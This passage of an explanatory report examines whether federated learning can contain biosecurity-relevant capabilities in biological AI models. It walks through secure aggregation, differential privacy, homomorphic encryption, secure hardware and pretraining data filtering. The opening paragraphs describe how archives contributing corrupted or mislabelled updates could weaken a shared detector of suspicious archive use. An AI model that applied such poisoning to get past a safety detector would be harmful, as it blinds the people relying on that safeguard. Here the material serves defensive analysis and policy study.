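Poisoning matters most to biosecurity when the shared model is a safeguard, such as the detector of suspicious archive use that Bloomfield and colleagues suggested. The detector's reliability depends on every archive contributing honestly.

The small number of examples makes this harder. In the earlier example of six archives with about 15 suspicious cases between them, each archive supplies a large share of the cases the detector learns from, and the others have too few to notice an error. Robust averaging is also a poor fit, because an archive with an unusual kind of misuse in its records will send an unusual update, and the server may discount information the other archives need.

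The archives have reason to worry about this even if they trust one another's intentions. Shejwalkar's group notes that a server cannot tell deliberate corruption from a system failure by looking at the updates, and an archive that mislabels its logs by accident can also weaken the detector. A good overall score would give little assurance, since ordinary use makes up nearly all of the records. The archives would do better to have someone outside the federation test each version on cases that no member supplied, and to keep their download limits and human reviewers even when the detector raises no alarm.

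## What do secure aggregation, differential privacy and secure hardware guarantee?

Secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption and secure hardware protect a federation's updates. Differential privacy also limits what the finished model reveals, and NIST considers it the most comprehensive way to do this.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the sites' updates to the server. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret number, which one site adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the secrets cancel when the server adds up the updates.

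Suppose laboratories A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and 1 for one weight. A and B agree on the number 5, which A adds to its update and B subtracts from its own. B and C agree on 2, which B adds and C subtracts. C and A agree on 1, which C adds and A subtracts.

| Laboratory | Update | Secrets | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +5 − 1 | 6 |
| B | 5 | −5 + 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −2 + 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 0 | 8 |

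In practice the secrets are large random numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a maximum value, as the hours do on a clock, so a masked update looks like any other random number. Each weight needs its own secrets, and exchanging millions of them would be slow. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), which set out the method for federated learning, instead has each pair of sites agree on one short secret and expand it into as many random-looking numbers as the model has weights. The sites agree on the secret by exchanging public keys through the server, which can't work out the secret from those keys.

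#### When a site drops out

The secrets cancel only if every message arrives. If C loses its connection after A and B have sent 6 and 2, the server's total is 8, but A's and B's updates add up to 7. Every site therefore splits its secrets into pieces beforehand and gives the pieces to the other sites. If a site drops out, the server can rebuild the missing secrets and correct the total once enough of the other sites send in their pieces.

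A dishonest server could abuse this repair by pretending that C's 0 never arrived and asking the others for C's secrets. These add up to −1, so the server would know that C's update was 1. The 2016 protocol prevents this by having each site also add a private random number, which it shares in pieces as well. For any one site, the others reveal the pieces of either its paired secrets or its private number, but never both. They also refuse to answer unless more than half of the sites are still taking part.

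The overhead of secure aggregation depends on the number of pairs of participants. Ten laboratories form 45 pairs, while 1,000 phones form 499,500. *Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) and *LightSecAgg* (2021) both identify rebuilding secrets after dropouts as a major bottleneck in large federations. This is a minor problem for a small consortium.

#### What the sum still reveals

*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri, 2026) estimates how much secure aggregation helps with a biological dataset, which measures gene activity in 1.26 million blood cells from 261 people, 162 of whom had lupus. In the paper's method, each site looks for patterns of gene activity that vary together across several cell types, and a coordinator merges the sites' patterns.

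They then ran a membership test on the results. The test had an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is guessing) with each site's own patterns and 0.61 with only the merged patterns, which are all that secure aggregation would reveal. They calculated what an attacker would see instead of running the cryptography, and they tried only one standard attack, so 0.61 is not an upper limit.

Small sites leaked the most because patterns computed from a few people fit those people closely. Without secure aggregation, the AUC was 0.61 with 130 donors per site and 0.98 with 20. Secure aggregation is therefore most useful for federations of many small sites.

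The merged patterns also predicted donors' ancestry (AUC 0.81) and sex (AUC 0.65). Secure aggregation can't prevent this because the information is in the result the sites wanted to compute.

A sum also hides little when few sites contribute to it. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract both from 8 and learn that C's was 1. Even in a large federation, one site may be the only contributor to a particular number. In a drug-discovery model like MELLODDY's, for example, a certain chemical fragment may appear in only one company's molecules. The other companies' updates to the weights for that fragment would be zero, so the sum would equal that one company's update.

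*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses this by revealing each number in the sum only if enough sites contributed a nonzero value to it. But to count the contributors, the protocol shows the server which entries in each site's update are zero. This could disclose which fragments a drug company's molecules contain. The paper says its method does not protect against someone inferring such general traits of a dataset.

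It also discusses an attack that rebuilds records from the positions of the zeros, but considers it unrealistic because the server would have to send the same client an unchanged model for hundreds of rounds, and the paper assumes that the server picks clients afresh each round. In a consortium where every laboratory joins every round, only the laboratories' own checks would prevent the server from doing this.

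Secure aggregation also sets no overall limit on leakage. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that an attacker may learn about individuals by comparing the totals from different rounds. MELLODDY's researchers used this method to link compounds to a company that joined or left.

Secure aggregation also doesn't ensure that the sum is correct. For correctness, *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) requires that the sites can detect a server that reports a false total and that a few dishonest sites can't corrupt the result. Protocols usually need extra steps to let the sites check the server's work and to stop dishonest sites from submitting invalid updates.

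### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about whether any one record went into it. Training of this kind includes random noise, so the same data could produce many different models. Let $M$ be the training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ two datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ any set of possible results. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every choice of $D$, $D'$ and $S$,

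$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.11, so adding the record makes any result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 1, a result can become up to about 2.7 times as likely.

The number δ (delta) allows for rare failures, which could be severe. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a NIST draft replaced by a final version in 2025, Near and Darais (2023) describe a procedure that picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes that person's data in full. This procedure satisfies the definition of differential privacy if δ is greater than $1/n$, so designers set δ far below $1/n$.

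#### Clipping and noise

Noise can hide a record only if the record's influence is limited. The standard method therefore computes a separate gradient for each record and shrinks, or clips, any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise, scaled in proportion to $C$, to every number in the total.

For example, the enzyme gradient of 30, 20 and 50 from an earlier section has a length of about 62. If $C$ is 10, clipping shrinks it to 4.9, 3.2 and 8.1. Noise with a typical size of 10 would then hide this enzyme's contribution almost completely. But if 1,000 enzymes had similar gradients, the last number in the total would be about 8,100, and the same noise would hardly matter. The noise therefore hides most details of a single record but leaves patterns that many records share.

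Each training step reveals a little more. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give an approximate formula for the total:

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

Here $q$ is the share of the records that each step uses, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise relative to $C$. Four times as many steps double ε, and twice as much noise halves it. The ε values of separate analyses of the same data also add up. Near and Darais give the example of ten analyses, each with an ε of 0.1, that have a total ε of at most 1. A consortium that trains a new model on the same records every year would have to count every model toward its total ε.

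If the server adds the noise for differential privacy, the sites have to trust it with their unprotected updates. If ten sites each add enough noise to protect themselves alone, the noise in the total is about 3.2 times as large as necessary. With secure aggregation, each site can add about a third of the full amount, because the server sees only the sum, which contains the full amount. The sites should add somewhat more in case some of them collude and subtract their own noise.

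*FPLIER* (2026), which describes a federated model of gene activity, accordingly treats secure aggregation and differential privacy as complementary.

#### The limit on membership inference

Let $S$ be the set of models for which a membership test flags a certain record as part of the training data. If the record was in the data, $P[M(D) \in S]$ is the chance that the test correctly flags it (the true-positive rate, TPR). If it was not, $P[M(D') \in S]$ is the chance of a false alarm (the false-positive rate, FPR). The definition then gives

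$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \text{FPR} + \delta$$

The table applies this to a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, when δ is close to zero.

| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026), a study of encrypted training, cites an attack that combined one client's updates from many rounds. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 25.3% of the training records, compared with 0.18% for an attack on a single snapshot. A differential privacy guarantee with an ε of 5 across all the rounds would have limited detection to about 15% at that false-alarm rate.

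The same reasoning applies to an attacker with a specific suspicion. If a drug company thinks there is an even chance that a rival has tested a certain molecule, a model trained with an ε of 1 can raise that estimate to at most 73%. With an ε of 8, the company could become almost certain.

These limits hold against any attack, including ones not yet invented, even if the attacker already knows every other record. Most real attackers know less and will do worse than the limit allows. According to Near and Darais, an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many real systems use values between 1 and 20. Values near the upper end don't always provide meaningful protection, and researchers have not settled how to choose ε.

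The guarantee covers only what the procedure releases. A thief who copies the records from a laboratory's own computers gets them without any noise.

#### One record or a whole site

Near and Darais use the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 drinks in a month, 610 of them to one customer, to show what a differential privacy guarantee covers. Differential privacy for individual purchases would hide whether that customer bought 610 drinks or 611, but not whether they bought many or few. Protecting all of a customer's purchases together would hide that too.

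Biological datasets often contain many related records. Faes's group had nearly 5,000 cells per donor on average, so a privacy guarantee for one cell would barely protect the donor. An enzyme laboratory may likewise measure dozens of variants of one enzyme, each with a single change.

Differential privacy, by definition, protects a group of related records less than a single record. Removing $k$ related records one at a time takes $k$ steps, and each step can change the odds of a given output by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so together they can change them by up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The allowance for rare failures also grows. If ε is 1, a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate can detect a single record at most 0.27% of the time, but it may detect a group of five related records up to 15% of the time. For a group of seven, there is no useful limit.

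A federation can instead apply differential privacy to whole sites. Neighbouring datasets then differ by all of one site's data, and the federation clips and adds noise to complete site updates rather than individual gradients. This could hide whether any one laboratory works on a particular enzyme family. In *From Pilots to Production*, a review of federated projects at US national laboratories and elsewhere, Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) note that scientific work often needs to protect institutions as the unit of privacy.

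Protecting sites is much harder when there are few of them. For the same guarantee in a single round, the noise in the average is proportional to $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of sites. An average over five companies would therefore have 200 times as much noise as an average over 1,000 participants. If each company supplied a fifth of the data, the noise would have to hide a fifth of what the model could learn.

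#### Why rebuilding a record is harder than detecting it

A membership test has to choose between two answers, while someone who wants to rebuild a record has to find it among many possibilities. When δ is zero, the chance of success is at most

$$\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\kappa$ is the chance of guessing the record correctly without seeing the model.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car whose number plate has four digits. There are 10,000 possible plates, so with an ε of 4 an attacker has at most about a 0.55% chance of guessing the right one. With the same ε, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data could become 98% sure.

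A consortium that worries only about someone extracting unpublished sequences can therefore use a larger ε, and so get a better model, than one that must also hide which organisms its members study. But a sequence's protection depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker rebuilding an unknown protein from nothing must choose among an enormous number of possible sequences. If the attacker knows everything except the amino acid at one position, there are only 20 possibilities, and an ε of 4 sets no useful limit under this formula.

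Hayes's group then worked out a tighter limit on reconstruction attacks against the standard training method. They assumed an attacker who had narrowed the target down to ten candidates, knew every other record and could see every noisy gradient. Blind guessing would succeed 10% of the time. With an ε of 4, the limit on any attack's success rate ranged from about 20% to 35%, depending on the training settings. Their own attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time at those two extremes, so the limits were close to what is possible. Two projects can therefore report the same ε and still differ in how well they protect records from reconstruction.

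Attacks without a shortlist succeeded only when privacy was much weaker. Attacks on handwritten digits began to work well at an ε somewhere between 100 and 1,000, and attacks on small colour photographs between 1,000 and 10,000.

#### What the noise costs

Hayes and colleagues also measured the accuracy of their photograph classifier:

| ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% |
| 10 | 89.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% |
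| No privacy | 93.9% |

The group worked under favourable conditions, training only the last layer of a network that had already learned from a large public collection of photographs. Even so, strong protection against membership inference reduced accuracy by about a third. An ε of 10 reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points but sets no useful limit on how well a membership test can perform at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

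Differential privacy has reduced accuracy more in biology, where datasets are often small. The loss was too great for MELLODDY's researchers. Faes's group found that with about 100 donors, the noise destroyed the patterns they were looking for at any meaningful level of privacy. They estimate that the method would become realistic with 1,000 donors or more. They could avoid the problem by looking only at genes already known to matter in the disease, but that worked because the pattern was already public.

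*FPLIER* relies on secure aggregation and leakage tests, and leaves differential privacy for future work because of its effect on accuracy. Researchers are developing methods that lose less accuracy, but Kotevska's group report that these have been shown to work only in controlled settings, not on very large deployed systems. These biological projects have therefore not used differential privacy, the protection with the firmest guarantee.

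### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A server can add the encrypted forms of 2, 5 and 1 and get an encrypted 8 that it can't decrypt, whereas secure aggregation would give it the 8 unencrypted.

In many federated designs, all the sites share one key and use it to decrypt the new model in each round. *BlindFL* (Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues, 2025) points out that this encryption does not protect against a dishonest site, which can send updates that steer the shared model into exposing another site's records and then use the decrypted model to recover them. The paper cites earlier work that isolated individual records this way even in updates combined from 1,000 participants. A server colluding with a single site could also use the shared key to read every update it had stored.

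Gronberg's group propose that each site send only part of its update in each round, which made these attacks much less effective in tests on small images. This also leaves less data to encrypt, which helps because full encryption is slow and uses a lot of memory. A separate machine issues new keys every round and releases the decryption key only after all the updates have arrived.

Sites can split a key rather than share it, so that several of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. This is especially useful when institutions hold different data about the same people. Faes and colleagues studied a version of their method for sites that had each measured different types of cell from the same donors. This version relies on a table of how similar the donors are to one another. An attacker who saw the table could identify every participant, with an AUC of 1.00. If the sites computed the table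 under encryption and released only the final patterns, the AUC would fall to 0.61, the same as in Faes and colleagues' simpler scheme.

#### A model that nobody holds

Kanpak and colleagues used a split key to keep the trained model itself secret. They argue that a model trained on confidential records may be a regulated or proprietary asset, which the participants may not be allowed to receive.

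In their system, every site starts with the same public model and trains a small add-on and a new final layer on its own records. It keeps the add-on and sends the server a single encrypted message containing the change in the final layer. The server combines the encrypted changes into a shared final layer that nobody ever decrypts. To use the model, a site runs the public part on its own computers and sends the encrypted result to the server, which applies the shared layer. A group of sites then converts the encrypted answer into a form that only the requesting site can read.

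Each site receives only the predicted category, such as "heat-resistant". A site that also received the scores behind it could reconstruct the shared layer by asking enough well-chosen questions. The system also limits how many questions each site may ask.

On four text tasks and one image task, the system was 61% to 79% accurate, while a site training alone was 20% to 48% accurate. The system kept 85% to 96% of the accuracy of a model that the sites could see. Its main drawback is speed. One answer took 7 to 29 minutes on a single processor core, or roughly one to four minutes with a graphics processor.

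The guarantee depends on the server following the protocol. A dishonest server could present part of the secret model as though it were an answer, and the sites would unknowingly help decrypt it. Kanpak's group prove that an honest server is necessary in any system where sites decrypt what a server gives them. They also assume that any colluding sites are too few to decrypt anything by themselves.

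The system was tested only on sorting inputs into categories. Extending it to models that generate new protein or DNA sequences would require further work. Because the server can't inspect the encrypted contributions, it can't screen them for poisoning.

### Secure hardware

Confidential computing relies on special processors instead of encrypted arithmetic. A program runs in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, so even the system's administrators don't see the data. The processor can also issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running, which is called attestation. A site can check this statement before it sends any data, as phones do in Google's 2026 system.

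An aggregator running on secure hardware could ease the conflict between hiding updates and inspecting them. It could decrypt each update inside the protected area, compare it with the others, calculate a median and release only the result. Calculating on decrypted updates is also much faster than calculating on encrypted ones.

Secure hardware requires the sites to trust the processor's manufacturer. They also have to trust that the program has no flaw that leaks data, and that nobody with physical access to the machine can defeat its protection. This last assumption is awkward if the sites chose the hardware because they distrust the server's operator, since the operator may have the machine in its own building. Attestation shows which program is running, but somebody still has to read the program and judge whether it is safe.

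Bloomfield and colleagues include confidential computing among the controls for their two highest Biosecurity Data Levels. They note that the hardware adds cost and complexity and is not yet widely available to academic researchers. They also doubt that it can keep sensitive data hidden throughout a research project, which they call an unsolved problem that "may be very difficult or impossible".

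It is easier to hide data from an administrator than from the scientists who use them. Scientists may have to look at odd values, correct mistakes and find out why an analysis failed, and each step can reveal part of the data. Secure hardware can't detect whether the approved program's output is dangerous, so a facility would still have to check the output before it leaves.

Kotevska and colleagues recommend combining encryption, secure aggregation, differential privacy and confidential computing so that a weakness in one does not expose everything. They would choose controls based on the threats each project faces, and use attested hardware for the most sensitive work. Projects should also check that models, performance figures and outputs are each safe to release before sharing them.

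Their review includes three US nuclear weapons laboratories that train language models together. The laboratories exchange only model weights, and they manage the remaining risk with other controls and release reviews. They have since used the system on their classified computers and on proprietary data. But Kotevska's group lists leakage from shared weights as an open problem, because nobody has yet measured it under realistic conditions in systems of that size.

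### How the protections compare

The table shows what each protection guarantees if it works as designed and the people it relies on are honest. None of the protections is meant to stop approved users from benefiting from what the model has learned, which is why the last column contains so few limits.

| Protection | Records | Facts about a dataset | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | Stay at each site, but updates and the model may leak them | Updates and record counts reveal some | No limit; every site gets the model |
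| Secure aggregation | Hides each site's update from the server, but not the sum or the model | Can hide which site a fact came from, but not the fact | No limit |
| Differential privacy for each record | Limits what anyone can learn about one record, less so for groups of related records | Little protection for patterns that many records share | No intended limit, though noise may weaken the model |
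| Differential privacy for each site | Limits what anyone can learn about all of one site's records | Limits what anyone can learn about one site's holdings | No intended limit, though noise may ruin the model if there are few sites |
| Homomorphic encryption, with sites decrypting the model | Hides updates from the server, but the sites' copies of the model may leak | Hidden from the server, but not fully from other sites | Keeps the model from the server, but every site gets it |
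| Homomorphic encryption, with nobody holding the full model | Hides updates and the shared part of the model | Answers to questions may reveal some | No site can copy the full model, but every site can use it |
| Secure hardware | Hides them from the machine's operator, but released results may leak | Released results may reveal some | Depends on whether the weights may leave the hardware, and on who may use the model |

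## If the records stay in place, does the capability stay in place too?

None of the protections described so far stops a federation's members from using what the shared model has learned, because the members train the model for that purpose. The federated OpenFold3 gained from all five companies' records, though no record left the company that owned it.

The argument that a capability can spread while the records stay in place has four steps:

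1. A federation trains a model so that its members can use what all their data teach.
2. Privacy tools limit what anyone can learn from the model about one record or one site.
3. A capability usually comes from patterns that many records share, and privacy tools deliberately leave those patterns in the model.
4. A model can therefore leak no record at all and still have the capability.

### Smoking and cancer

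A pattern in data can survive privacy protection. In a standard example from privacy research, a study can show that smoking causes cancer while revealing almost nothing about any participant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers follow 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers, and 1,500 of the smokers and 100 of the non-smokers get lung cancer. One person's diagnosis changes one of these counts by one. The researchers can hide any one diagnosis by adding random noise with a typical size of one or two to each count, which gives differential privacy with an ε of 1. They might publish 1,502 and 99. Readers can learn very little from these figures about whether a particular participant fell ill, but they can still see that smokers got lung cancer about 15 times as often.

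An insurer that reads the study and learns that Mr S smokes will raise its estimate of his cancer risk to about 15%. It would do the same if he had never taken part.

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) used Mr S in a dispute about the US Census Bureau's plan to use differential privacy for its 2020 figures. Kenny and colleagues had guessed people's ethnicity from their surnames and where they lived, and had checked the guesses against about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The guesses were about as accurate with the new protection as with the ordinary 2010 figures, and Kenny's group concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

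Bun's group replied that the test had shown the method working as intended, and that this was "science," not "a privacy compromise." They said the guesses relied on a general link between names, places and ethnicity, and a person who moved across the country could get a different guess.

Differential privacy protects census records well, but it doesn't stop a general finding from spreading. It wouldn't help a government keep the link between smoking and cancer secret, because its designers meant it to let such findings through.

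### Patterns that no site could see alone

Federated training can also produce knowledge that no member had before. Suppose the three enzyme laboratories want to know whether a certain change to an enzyme raises its working temperature. They have 10, 30 and 60 measurements of the effect. The true effect is 3 degrees, but a single measurement is typically off by 10 degrees.

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so the laboratories' own estimates are typically off by 3.2, 1.8 and 1.3 degrees. The smallest laboratory can't distinguish the effect from chance, and the middle one can only suspect it. With all 100 measurements, the typical error is 1 degree and the effect is fairly clear, so the smallest laboratory learns something it could not have learned from its own records.

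Differential privacy barely changes this result. Let $s$ be the typical error of one measurement, $R$ the width of the range that the laboratories allow measurements to take, and $n$ the number of measurements. If a trusted server adds the noise in the standard way for a single average, the typical error of the answer is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + 2\left(\frac{R}{\varepsilon n}\right)^2}$$

The first term is the ordinary uncertainty and the second is the privacy noise. If $s$ is 10 degrees, $R$ is 40 and ε is 1, the noise raises the typical error from 1 degree to 1.15 with 100 measurements, but only from 0.316 to 0.321 with 1,000. The privacy noise shrinks faster than the ordinary uncertainty as measurements accumulate, so a larger federation can learn a pattern more precisely while protecting each record equally well.

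A biological model learns far more than one average, and its training takes many steps, each of which needs noise. In practice the noise can weaken a capability, as it did in MELLODDY's tests, and the effect is largest when there are few records. But the noise also weakens legitimate uses, and nobody can limit it to the harmful ones.

The argument also fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. Sometimes the dangerous knowledge is a single result, such as an experiment showing that a particular variant is unusually harmful. Record-level differential privacy would limit how much the model could learn from that experiment. The limit would be looser if several sites had made the same finding, as it is for any group of related records.

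### Leaving data out of training

The argument assumes that a model's abilities come from its data. Some developers have in effect tested this assumption by leaving out viral data to reduce the risk of misuse.

EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes the open version of ESM3, a protein-design model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. The company removed data related to viruses from the training data, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. Bloomfield and colleagues report that leaving out viral proteins noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on virus-related tests.

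The developers of Evo 2, the genomic model that Mao's group searched for memorised sequences, made a similar choice. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) report in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans) out of its training data. The model then did poorly at predicting the effects of changes in the genomes of human viruses. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*, it produced only random DNA when asked to generate the sequences of such viruses.

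In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) take the Evo 2 result as evidence that the composition of a dataset shapes what a model can do. But each developer made one decision about one product, so it is hard to know how far the finding extends.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested it more systematically for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at three tasks on viral proteins: filling in hidden amino acids, predicting the effect of a mutation and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch. They did almost as well as before on other proteins. The losses were concentrated in proteins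 from viruses that infect humans.

The losses also grew with model size. If large models could predict viral proteins from data on other proteins, we would expect the losses to shrink as the models grew, so this is fairly good evidence that the specific data matter. Later training can restore at least part of the lost performance, which makes exclusion a weaker safeguard but supports the view that the capability comes from the data.

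All of these tests score predictions about sequences and proteins. They don't measure whether anyone could use the predictions to cause harm, which would also depend on laboratory skill and equipment. The experiments also removed very broad categories of data, whereas a federation would typically add a small, specialised collection to a model already trained on other data. The federated OpenFold3 project suggests that a small collection can improve a model a great deal, but it concerned drug molecules. Bloomfield's group call for systematic tests of how much particular datasets contribute.

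#### Could a model learn the same thing from ordinary data?

Biosecurity Data Levels are based on the assumption that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues give special weight to functional data, which are laboratory measurements of what a biological sequence does. They reason that cells and organisms are so complex that the sequence alone is a poor guide to behaviour. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues likewise described the shortage of functional data as a barrier to more capable models.

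Bloomfield's group acknowledge that this assumption may fail. Several models already make useful predictions about viruses from sequences alone. The group say they would have to revise their levels if large models can generalise well enough from plentiful but less specific data.

Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, are more confident in the link between data and capability, citing evidence that models perform steadily worse the further they move from their training data. Hanke and Pannu also helped write the Biosecurity Data Level proposal, so this view is not entirely independent. Trump's group worry more about generalisation, suggesting that large genomic collections, even from unregulated organisms, may contribute to advanced capabilities once a developer combines them for training.

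Federated learning fails to contain the capability whether the capability depends on a few sensitive datasets or can be acquired from ordinary data. In the first case, training on the sensitive datasets passes the capability to the shared model. In the second, keeping the sensitive records in place won't stop someone from acquiring it by training on ordinary data.

The disagreement affects which federations deserve attention. On Bloomfield's view, a consortium of enzyme or crop laboratories poses little concern. On Trump's view, the combined size of the consortium's data could matter even if no single collection looked sensitive, and federated learning makes it much easier to combine collections that their owners would never have pooled.

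### What keeping the records in place still achieves

Federated learning does protect against the theft of records. If several institutions copied their data to one archive, a single break-in or dishonest employee could expose everything. A federation is stricter than the download limits in the Biosecurity Data Levels, because nobody downloads the records.

A stolen dataset is more versatile than a stolen model. A thief can combine the dataset with other data and use it to train many different models, including with methods that don't exist yet. A model can do only what it has learned, or what someone manages to build on top of it. Hanke's group makes the related point that when only one developer holds the data, others can't easily retrain a model on it, so they can't easily reproduce the original model's abilities.

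For the same reason, the trained model is more sensitive. Hanke's group would often give a model trained on exclusive data a higher risk score, because its abilities are less likely to exist in a model that anyone can download. A federation of laboratories with unpublished data would produce this kind of model. Its weights might add more to what the rest of the world can do when the members have guarded their records better.

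#### Withdrawing and keeping logs

An owner that keeps its records can refuse to join the next project or leave the current one partway through, and it doesn't have to trust anyone's promise to delete a copy. This is an advantage over pooling, where a withdrawn dataset may survive on a partner's backup disks.

But withdrawal affects only future training. A laboratory that leaves after round 50 has already influenced 50 versions of the model, and its partners have copies of them. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, but Hanke's group describe these as less explored than filtering and probably easier to defeat.

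Each site can also log every training program that runs on its data, along with who approved it and when. Bloomfield's group value such logs because they help investigators trace misuse afterwards. A site can also refuse a program it doesn't recognise, which it could not do once its data were on someone else's computer. However, the logs only cover training at the site, and any misuse of the model would happen later, on whatever computer held the weights.

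#### Keeping the weights closed as well

A system could also combine local records with closed weights, so that approved users can send questions to the model but can't copy it. The table shows who could do what under different arrangements, assuming no data leaks and nobody breaks the rules.

| Records | Trained weights | Who could train another model on the records | Who can use this model |
|---|---|---|---|
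| Public | Public | Anyone | Anyone |
| Public | Closed | Anyone | Approved users, though others could train something similar |
| Kept at each site | Public | The sites | Anyone |
| Kept at each site | Held by every site | The sites | The sites, and anyone to whom they pass the weights |
| Kept at each site | Closed | The sites | Approved users |

The last arrangement offers the best protection, but it needs both closed weights and private data. Hanke's group point out that closed weights leave some risk when the training data and code are public, because someone can train the model again. Keeping the data private makes retraining much harder. The best argument for including federated learning in a containment plan is that it makes closed weights more useful.

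Ordinary federated learning can't keep the weights from the members, because each site needs the current weights to train the model. To withhold them during training, a consortium would need something extra, such as the encrypted system that Kanpak's group built or secure hardware at every site.

A trusted research environment is a simpler way to keep the weights closed, because everything is checked before it leaves. Bloomfield's group names several that already work for health records, including OpenSAFELY in England, though none trains AI models on a large scale. An institution unwilling to send its records to such a facility might accept a federated design with closed weights, which would justify the extra complexity.

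Closed weights also have limits. An approved user may misuse the model's answers. Hanke's group also warn that people can illegally copy data and code from systems that restrict access to approved users. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) notes that closing a tool may achieve less if AI agents can reproduce it from public information.

#### Testing a model before it spreads

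Trump and colleagues recommend that after a developer discovers a worrying capability, outside experts have time to test the model and strengthen defences before others get access. They take the idea from cybersecurity, where Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find and fix software flaws.

A federation that sends every version to every site has no such period for its own members. If a test after round 40 revealed an alarming capability, each member would already have the weights from round 40, or at least from round 39. The consortium could still delay a public release, which would protect against misuse by outsiders but not by members.

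Testing matters more for a federated model because nobody can inspect the whole training set. Trump et al. observe that inaccessible datasets leave outsiders unsure what a model can do. Members of a federation are partly outsiders too, since each has seen only its own records. A reviewer trying to predict the model's abilities from its data would have to rely on each site's description of its records.

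### Doubts about controlling data at all

No architecture can contain knowledge that is already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), reporting on the Biosecurity Data Levels, noted that nobody can recall high-risk biological data once they reach the open web. The rules from Bloomfield's group cover only new data. A federation that trained on copies of public sequences would therefore not contain the knowledge in them, however carefully each site guarded its copy.

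Bloomfield's group think controls on new data could be among the most effective measures available. Computing power and code are easy to get, while good biological data are expensive and take expertise to produce. The group also argue that developers can release models openly with less worry if the most sensitive data stay restricted. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have already justified releasing their weights by pointing to the data they filtered out.

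This reasoning assumes that the restricted data never reach the model. Federated learning trains the model on those data, so a consortium can't use the same argument to claim that an open release is safer, even if it has excellent control over its records.

Some researchers doubt that AI models add much risk. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, reported that experts were divided over whether AI could help anyone design an effective pandemic pathogen. Past weapons programmes often failed because of practical obstacles that information alone would not have removed. In early tests, chatbots helped little more than the internet did, though a later model gave experts measurable help. At the time, no one had publicly reported a direct test of the misuse potential of specialised biological design tools.

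Wheeler wrote in February 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the early chatbot results are now weak evidence. The point about practical obstacles holds up better, but it is a reason to think the danger is smaller, not that federated learning contains it.

Other critics worry that the controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), from the University of Virginia, finds the case for tiered controls compelling but asks how they would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield's group make an exception for serious outbreaks, but it would help only once somebody had decided that an outbreak was serious enough. That is hardest to judge in the first weeks, when fast sharing helps most. A federation would also need time to agree on common formats.

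Pannu's group wrote that attempts to restrict scientific information face "acute practical and legal challenges", and concluded that safeguards should be narrow. Bloomfield's group wrote that their system would work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules, since open data cross borders easily. A federation could include several countries without moving any records between them, which might make international cooperation easier, but every participating country would receive the model's weights.

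The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats data controls as one of several measures, though few developers have adopted any of them. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis that found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 biological AI models.

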